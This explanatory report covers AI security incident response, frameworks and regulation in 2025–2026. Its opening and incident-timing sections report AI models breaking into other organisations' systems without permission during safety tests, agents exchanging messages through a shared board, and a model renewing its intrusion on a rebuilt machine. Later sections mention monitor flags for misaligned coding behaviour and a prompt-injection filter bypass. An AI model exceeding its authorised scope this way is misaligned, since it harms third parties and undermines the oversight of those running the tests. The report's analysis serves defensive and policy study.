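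Google acknowledged on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May, Mynavi News reports. Meta has also disclosed an intrusion by its Muse Spark 1.1 model during an evaluation.

### How long each response took

The table compares the three main cases. Hugging Face and OpenAI have separate columns because each responded to the same intrusion without knowing about the other's part in it.

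| Step | Drift (2025) | Misuse of Claude (2025) | Hugging Face (2026) | OpenAI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | None known before August | No date published | Probably the weekend of 11 July | About 26 May |
| Detection | By 20 August | Mid-September | Week of 13 July | 19 July |
| Containment | 20 August for Salesforce; 28 August or later for other connections | Over the next ten days | By 16 July | 19 to 29 July |
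| Notice to those affected | By 26 August, with a wider warning on 28 August | No dates published | 16 July | 20 July |
| Public disclosure | 26 August, by Google | 13 November | 16 July | 21 July |

Mitiga's co-founder, writing in TechRadar, cites delays of 72 days for the Philadelphia tip, 84 days for the Australian breach and about four months for Google's case. Statements from the police, the Australian government and Google support these figures, but each measures a different delay. The 72 days end when Anthropic discovered the tip, and the police learned of it nine days later. The 84 days end when OpenAI sent its notice. Google's four months end with its public admission, so they do not measure how long the three companies waited to be told.

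Dividing each delay into detection and notice makes the cases easier to compare.

| Incident | Began | Laboratory detected it | Laboratory gave notice | Days to detection | Days from detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 8 | 1 |
| Earliest of Anthropic's test intrusions | April | 24 July | 27 July | At least 85 | 3 |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 54 | 30 |
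| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 | 9 |

In all four cases, detecting the incident took longer than giving notice of it. Legal deadlines that start when an organization becomes aware of an incident would therefore have shortened only the smaller part of most of these delays. The exception is the Medicare case, where a 72-hour limit would have saved almost four weeks.

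Victims were not a reliable backup for detecting intrusions. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two companies that Anthropic reached had not, and neither had the Australian government. Actual delays across the industry are probably longer than those in the table, because it can include only incidents that somebody eventually found.

### Which failures had the frameworks anticipated?

Earlier security work had already described many of these failures. Drift's customers depended on a supplier that held powerful credentials for them, a risk that both the CSF and SP 800-53 cover. At OpenAI, many separate test runs used the same credential for the same package service. The message board was an unusually literal example of the leaks through shared mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

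Anthropic and its testing partner could each have checked whether the test machines were offline, but neither did. Six agencies published advice on agents in May 2026, and GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists isolation, continuous monitoring and checks on third-party tools among the recommended measures. The advice came too late for the April intrusion, but conventional guidance already recommended all three. Anthropic also had complete transcripts of what its models had done, but these were of little use for detection because nobody read them until another company had an incident.

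OpenAI concluded that fundamentals such as least privilege and strong separation between systems matter as much as ever. This seems right, but a company whose models can find unknown flaws needs several such barriers, because it must expect some to fail.

The frameworks gave less help with the decision on 27 June. Under SP 800-61, an event counts as an incident if it is unauthorized or breaks a policy, but the agents had been told to hack, so responders could reasonably read the scan as part of the test. No established guidance covered when a hacking test becomes an attack, or whether messages between agents were a cause for concern. Under the Key Practices of October 2026, the events of late May would probably have counted as at least a near-miss, but that document appeared three months after the intrusion.

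Conventional recovery guidance also did not cover what happened on 8 July. OpenAI had rebuilt the compromised service, as that guidance recommends, but the guidance does not include checking whether the intruder was a model that had learned the behaviour in training and would try again on the new machine.

Another gap is that incident plans usually list only customers, suppliers and authorities to notify. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 had to warn organisations with which they might have had no relationship. This is partly a failure of preparation, since SP 800-61 does cover communication with outside parties. OpenAI used a public mailbox to contact Canberra, although it had a month to find a better address.

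Hugging Face's difficulty with its logs was newer still, because responders have long had to plan for losing their network or email during an attack, but not for safeguards in their analysis software blocking the evidence. An AI provider could reduce the problem by approving a company's responders in advance, so that the provider's safeguards let them submit attack logs. Until providers offer this reliably, a company that wants to use AI in an investigation needs to test its fallback model on real attack logs beforehand.

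## Are the frameworks followed, and do they improve security?

An organisation may adopt a framework without changing what its staff do, and any changes may not prevent harm. Many surveys cover the adoption of AI security policies, but there is less evidence on whether adoption changes behaviour, and almost none on whether it makes AI incidents rarer or less harmful. The best evidence on harm comes from conventional software.

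### Policies, plans and tests

ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people worldwide in 2026, according to BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*. Ninety per cent believed that employees in their organisation used AI. According to ISACA, only 38 per cent reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28 per cent in 2025, and only 12 per cent reported a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system.

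ISACA's poll also asked how quickly the respondent's organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident. About a third (32 per cent) thought it could do so within an hour, and 56 per cent did not know. Some of those who did not know may work in departments that would never have to do it. The remaining 12 per cent is harder to discount, because containment depends on somebody having tried the shutdown before.

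Most other surveys come from companies that sell security products. Netskope (2026) found that 73 per cent of organisations had AI tools but only 7 per cent enforced security policy in real time, and it sells tools for doing so. TechInformed reports that in a survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals for the security company Check Point, 77 per cent had made at least moderate changes to their security strategy because of AI, but only 26 per cent considered their systems ready or nearly ready for AI.

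These questions differ too much to give a single adoption rate. A formal AI policy is also weak evidence that an organisation follows NIST's or the UK's guidance, since it may only list which chatbots staff can use.

Having an incident response plan doesn't make an organisation ready to use it, even in ordinary cybersecurity. Sygnia, which sells incident response, surveyed more than 600 senior security decision-makers. Ninety-nine per cent had a formal response plan, yet 73 per cent said they would not be fully ready to carry it out if a significant attack came the next day, according to Digital IT News' *2026 CISO Survey*. If AI plans become as common, many organisations will probably not be fully ready to carry those out either.

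### What frontier developers disclose

Developers could use RAND's five security levels to state how strong an attacker they can stop, but they mostly publish aims and lists of measures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in 2025 that 11 companies' policies covered the security of model weights, though that alone commits the companies to very little.

Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale. According to the newsletter ailabwatch, it recommends protection from roughly level 2 to roughly level 4, depending on what a model can do. Level 4 applies once models have largely replaced people in AI research. ailabwatch says the framework lacks the details that would make its plans credible. It also says OpenAI's stated controls at the time sounded like level 2 or slightly better.

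An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a future standard that would protect weights from theft by states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found no other company with that aim, though it doubted that Anthropic would meet that standard in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that RAND's level 4 appears in the industry recommendations, while Anthropic's existing, lower standard continues to apply to its models. Anthropic therefore seems to recommend protection against states for the whole industry now, rather than promise it alone. This is more honest if no company can achieve this protection without government help, but it leaves outsiders with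 less to hold Anthropic to.

Outside estimates are rough. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts the leading companies at about level 3 on RAND's scale, enough to stop organised criminals and insiders but not states. It also describes a breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The breach points to a basic problem with controlling contractors' logins, but it doesn't refute the estimate, because RAND's levels concern the theft of weights, not unauthorised use of a model.

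Companies disclosed more in the second half of 2026, after their models became much better at hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI required isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection of weights and broader monitoring for work on such models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also promised to give outside testing partners its recommended security controls, which was sensible given the repeated leaks from test environments that year.

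In November Anthropic disclosed that it had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. We can't tell from the number alone how serious the issues were or how many remain. CISA warns against treating a high count of vulnerabilities as a bad sign, and that applies here too, because Anthropic was evidently looking hard for them.

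No frontier developer appears to have published an outside auditor's verdict on which RAND level it meets. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known independent comparison. Seven experts graded nine developers on evidence up to June, and the grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. None of the 37 indicators specifically covers the protection of model weights, so a good grade is little evidence that a developer's weights are safe from theft.

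### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA's pledge is the closest thing to a trial of voluntary guidance for software makers. In May 2024, 68 companies promised to make measurable progress on seven goals within a year. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists them: increasing the use of multi-factor login, eliminating default passwords, removing whole classes of vulnerability, getting more customers to install patches, publishing a policy for people who report flaws, making vulnerability records more complete, and giving customers more information about intrusions.

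More than 250 companies had signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge, according to CISA, and the total had reached 367 by July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). Six months into the pledge, companies that The Record contacted described real improvements. Jack Cable, who helped lead the work at CISA, said the pledge had "exceeded expectations" in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*.

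Signatories of CISA's Secure by Design pledge largely assess their own progress. CISA says each company may decide how to meet a goal and how to demonstrate it, and may start with only some of its products. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to the companies' own accounts without endorsing any company or product. Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd credited Google, Tenable and Trend Micro with sharing their progress, but found the pledge's impact after six months limited because some other signatories had not been transparent.

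Even with perfect reporting, it would be hard to tell what the pledge achieved. Companies that were already improving had the most reason to sign, and nobody set up a comparison with similar companies that didn't sign. The pledge probably helped security staff at some companies win arguments about budgets. There is no good evidence yet that customers of signatories suffer fewer break-ins.

### Fewer memory flaws in Android

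Google has much stronger evidence for one secure-by-design practice, the use of programming languages that prevent most memory-safety flaws. These flaws are mistakes in how a program manages the computer's memory, and they can let an attacker read or overwrite data that the program should have protected. Programmers who write in C or C++ manage memory themselves, while the newer language Rust rules out most such mistakes through built-in checks. Google left most of Android's old code alone and concentrated on writing new code in safer languages, because code tends to lose its flaws over time as people find them. Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025) explains this reasoning.

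Memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025. Because the count also fell, an increase in other flaws cannot be the only reason for the lower share.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The Rust figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single flaw, and people have had much longer to search the older code, but neither problem could plausibly explain such a large gap.

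That flaw also illustrates defence in depth. It would have let a program write past the end of its allotted memory, but Android places guard areas around some blocks of memory, so the program would have crashed instead of giving an attacker control.

Using Rust did not slow the developers down either. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review. The figures Vander Stoep reports are Google's own, but they undermine the usual assumption that safer software must cost more to make.

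Google's success shows that the practice works, but it does not show that government guidance works, because the company began this work before CISA published its principles in 2023. Google also measured flaws, not break-ins. Since an attacker needs only one flaw, break-ins may not fall in proportion to the number of flaws.

### Is there anything comparable for AI?

Nobody seems to have a similar record for an AI product in actual use, with years of counts from before and after a design change. This is partly because prompt injection is as hard to count as it is to list in CVE. A better measure would be how often attacks succeed against a fixed version, but attackers adapt, so a test set soon becomes too easy.

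Designs such as CaMeL have done well on benchmarks, but the evidence for them is roughly at the stage it was for safer programming languages before they were used in phones. OpenAI has tested models on something closer to real work, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology. This result compares two models rather than two sets of security practices, and it depends on what OpenAI's monitors detect.

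In a survey by the consultancy Kroll, 89 per cent of organisations with very low cyber maturity had experienced an AI-related security incident. Even among those with very high maturity, the figure was 54 per cent. The gap fits the view that AI mostly amplifies existing weaknesses in ordinary security, but it is only a correlation, and Kroll sells help with becoming more mature. Organisations that have just had a bad incident may also rate themselves lower, which would exaggerate the gap. However, mature organisations probably detect more of their incidents, which would make the true gap wider.

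### What tabletop exercises tested

CISA's JCDC held its first tabletop exercise on AI incidents in 2024. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia to talk through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system and decide how they would respond, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. They were there to find out what information companies and agencies could share, and where their response plans fell short.

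Cisco, whose staff took part in the first exercise with OpenAI, Microsoft, the FBI and others, drew familiar lessons from it: responders need secure ways to exchange information early, attackers increasingly target freely available models and software libraries, and agencies and companies have to trust one another before an incident. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, hosted by Scale AI in San Francisco, where more than 90 experts tried out a draft of the playbook that CISA published in 2025.

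The exercises therefore led to changes in a document. They did not measure whether a team with the playbook responds faster than one without it, and the published accounts don't describe which decisions participants got wrong.

RAND's European exercises produced more specific findings. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had state backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a freely downloadable model with the same abilities appeared, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much.

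The officials had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also could not independently judge the model's risks and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. These findings are useful, but reading about the exercise may not change how officials behave in a real crisis.

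Other exercises involve AI less directly. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes a simulated Taiwan crisis for members of the US House of Representatives, in which the attacks included prompt injection against AI systems. The US Army's exercise in April 2026 was about using AI to defend networks, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

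A live exercise tests defenders better than a discussion does because they can fail. In NATO's Cyber Coalition, which ended in early December 2026, about 1,800 people spent seven days defending digital copies of their own countries' systems against a team of hackers. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that one of Ireland's two teams lost control of its virtual power grid for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering it. AI played a surprisingly small part in the exercise. Organisers could probably add a hijacked AI agent and time how long each team takes to cut off its permissions.

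Lessons from exercises also get lost. The US federal government has no formal system for tracking what it learns from its national preparedness exercises, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis that Legis1 summarises. A company can do better cheaply by timing a shutdown of one AI system, fixing whatever went wrong and repeating the test three months later.

### Should the guidance be binding?

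The main argument for binding rules is that customers bear the consequences of a vendor's poor security. If a mail assistant leaks patients' records, the hospital has to deal with the patients and the regulators, while the vendor has already been paid. Buyers also cannot easily tell a well-designed assistant from a badly designed one, so a vendor that spends more on security may lose sales to cheaper competitors.

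Chris Hughes, a security adviser at Endor Labs and a fellow at CISA, made a similar point about the 2023 guidelines for secure AI development. He counted the word "should" about 51 times in them and told Dark Reading that people under commercial pressure tend not to do what isn't required of them (*CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules*). But he also said that compliance can be bureaucratic and may shut out younger companies.

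Defenders of voluntary guidance add that nobody yet knows the right rules. If a 2023 law had required every AI assistant to have a filter for injected instructions, vendors would have had to keep paying for those filters even after EchoLeak got past one in 2025. They might then have had less money and attention for a more effective defense, which is to limit what their assistants can do.

This objection is strong against rules that prescribe a method, but much weaker against rules about outcomes or well-understood practices. Avoiding default passwords and testing the off switch, for example, will remain sensible under any plausible advance in AI.

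According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach dangerous limits, and some of them cite what competitors might do. A rule that binds every developer would remove that reason. But a company will sometimes accept a delay without being forced to, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it decided to delay training its next model, partly to improve the security of its weights.

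Anthropic itself wants legislation. The Decoder reports that the company's June 2026 proposal includes security requirements for model weights, independent evaluators, penalties for false statements and power for an agency to block risky models. Evaluators would be rated and assigned, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. Large developers can afford these measures more easily than small rivals can, so the details should be examined, but this advantage is hardly a reason to reject the idea.

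RAND sets out four models for frontier AI security, ranging from legal enforcement to self-regulation: government-enforced standards for high-risk developers, a government programme that authorises developers to sell to federal agencies, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation with closer government help. The second and third would give companies a commercial reason to accept checks without a general licensing law.

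### What the EU requires

The EU has turned parts of secure by design into law, mostly as broad duties. Its current timetable is as follows.

| Law | Covers | Main security duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
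| AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on | 2 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Software and connected devices sold in the EU | Secure design, secure default settings and security updates | 11 December 2027; reporting duties since 11 September 2026 |

Article 15 is unusual in naming attacks on AI. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

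The word "appropriate" is vague, and the technical standards meant to define it in detail were not ready in time. Supporters of voluntary guidance can argue that this delay proves lawmakers moved too early, but it could equally show that nobody hurries to finish a standard until a law depends on it. In many high-risk uses, providers will assess their own compliance, so a binding duty does not always bring an independent check.

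The Cyber Resilience Act will apply to more AI products, because it isn't limited to high-risk ones. Its requirements are close to CISA's voluntary guidance. Makers must assess risks during design, reduce the attack surface, ship secure default settings and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. If a high-risk AI system is also covered by this law and meets its essential requirements, the EU will treat it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

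Makers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, which will be awkward for AI assistants because prompt injection is well known. The law counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. Without this limit, the requirement might keep most mail assistants off the market. A maker could argue that an injected instruction achieves little against an assistant that cannot send mail without approval. If regulators accept that argument, makers will have a legal incentive to limit their assistants' permissions.

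### The US mixture

US federal policy relies mainly on voluntary standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. California goes a little further with SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. Each company still chooses its own level of security, but the state can penalise it for not following its published framework.

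Government purchasing can give companies a reason to follow voluntary standards. In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to use software only from makers who attested to following practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. It withdrew that instruction in January 2026 and left agencies to decide what assurance they need. Agencies can still put security terms in contracts, and officials in RAND's European exercises saw public funding and procurement as ways to get more information from developers. This works best on companies that want government business and won't affect a start-up that sells only to private businesses.

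That start-up could be sued for negligence. A customer would generally have to show that the vendor owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. A court might use NIST's guidance to judge what care was reasonable. But software contracts often cap or exclude the vendor's liability, many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and a customer may struggle to prove why a model did what it did. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability will make claims easier for individuals by treating software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective program won't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover a company's own financial losses, so the hospital whose assistant leaked its records would still depend on its contract.
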